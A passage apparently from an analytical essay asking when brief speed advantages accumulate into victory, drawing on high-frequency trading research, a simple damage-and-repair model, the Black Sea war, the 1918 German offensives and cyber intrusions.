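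As traders got faster, the typical price gap shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011. The profit from a typical gap hardly changed, and neither did the number of gaps, except for rises when markets were volatile. Budish and his co-authors estimated that this one pair of products was worth about $75 million a year to the traders who got there first. One company spent about $300 million on a cable between the two cities that cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links were soon faster.

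The trading data show that advantages can become much shorter without becoming less valuable. An edge of a few milliseconds can be enough to take the whole profit, because a computer can complete a trade in that time. In the window model's terms, traders' conversion time fell along with the window. The same might happen in an automated cyber attack, but not in an advance on land.

Traders also don't have to invent the price gaps they exploit, because prices move all day and create new ones. A military has to find each new use and may run out of good ones. The biggest difference is that traders keep their profits, so small gains add up automatically. An army that takes a village can lose it again, and the enemy can replace the men and equipment it lost there.

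Budish and his co-authors proposed that exchanges settle trades in batches, for example ten times a second, so that being a few milliseconds faster would be worth very little. No exchange sets the rules in war, but a defender's depth and reserves similarly reduce the value of being slightly faster.

### When do brief advantages add up?

Whether the faster side can win depends on how much damage the rival repairs between advantages. Suppose each advantage costs the rival 5 per cent of its full strength, and the rival repairs a fifth of its outstanding damage before the next one. Its unrepaired damage is 5 per cent after the first advantage, 9 per cent after the second and 12.2 per cent after the third, and it levels off at 25 per cent however long the faster side continues. If the rival's army would collapse at 40 per cent, the faster side would never defeat it this way, despite winning every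 exchange.

If AI lets the leader strike twice as often with the same effect, the rival repairs only about 11 per cent of the damage between strikes. Its losses head towards 47 per cent, and its army collapses after the seventeenth strike. But if each advantage also lasts half as long and does half the damage, losses level off at about 24 per cent, and the leader gains nothing from the extra speed.

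Shorter advantages may do even less than that, because attackers need time to get into position. If troops take two weeks to move up, an advantage that lasts six weeks gives them four weeks of fighting. Two advantages of three weeks each give them only two weeks in total, and three advantages of two weeks each give them none. Traders have almost no such delay, which is largely why shorter gaps kept their value for them.

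The Black Sea fits the case where losses accumulate. Turkey closed its straits to the warring countries' warships in 2022, so Russia could not easily bring in replacements from its other fleets. Every ship that Ukraine sank was gone for the rest of the war, even if Russia later learned to stop that type of drone. On land, by contrast, both armies replace drones within weeks and recruit new soldiers every month. The bombing of Hamburg in 1943 was more like the land war, because German air defences recovered before Bomber Command could cause similar destruction in other cities.

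*Accelerating Adaptation on the Western Front and Today* (Lynch, 2021) draws lessons for modern forces from how armies adapted in the First World War. Between March and July 1918, the Germans launched five major offensives, using small groups of assault troops that slipped past strongpoints. The first gained up to forty miles, more than any attack in the west since 1914. Each offensive slowed when the troops outran their artillery and supplies, and the Allies brought up reserves to close the gap.

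Germany lost several hundred thousand men whom it could not replace, including many of its best assault troops. Meanwhile more than 200,000 American soldiers were arriving in France every month. The Germans won a series of brief advantages, but they weakened faster than their enemy did.

In August the Allies began their own series of offensives. At Amiens, on 8 August, they advanced up to eight miles in a day with more than 400 tanks. Four days later, only about six of the tanks were fit for action. The British stopped the attack and struck in a different sector. The Allies repeated this pattern along the front until the war ended in November, forcing Germany to keep rushing its shrinking reserves from place to place.

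The Allies also had more men, guns and food, and nobody can say how much tactics contributed to their victory, so the victory is limited evidence for the value of speed. CSIS's *Out-Adapting the Enemy* argues that larger numbers are efficient only when an army keeps adapting how it uses them. The German offensives suggest that adaptation also needs numbers, because an attacker that loses many men in each success can run out of strength before its opponent does.

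The faster side could try to target what its rival is slow to restore. Different parts of a military learn at different speeds, and Ryan thinks an enemy can exploit the seams between their cultures. Warships, experienced pilots and stocks of air-defence missiles take years to rebuild, so repeated small losses of these would add up. Trench positions, cheap drones and radio settings can be restored quickly, so even repeated successes against them may achieve little.

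Cyber attacks can have temporary or lasting effects. An organisation with good backups can often restore wiped computers within days or weeks, so a faster attacker may have to start again each time. But stolen information can't be taken back, so an intruder who copies a few weapon designs during each brief break-in could end up with most of an opponent's plans, even if the defender closes every hole soon after finding it.
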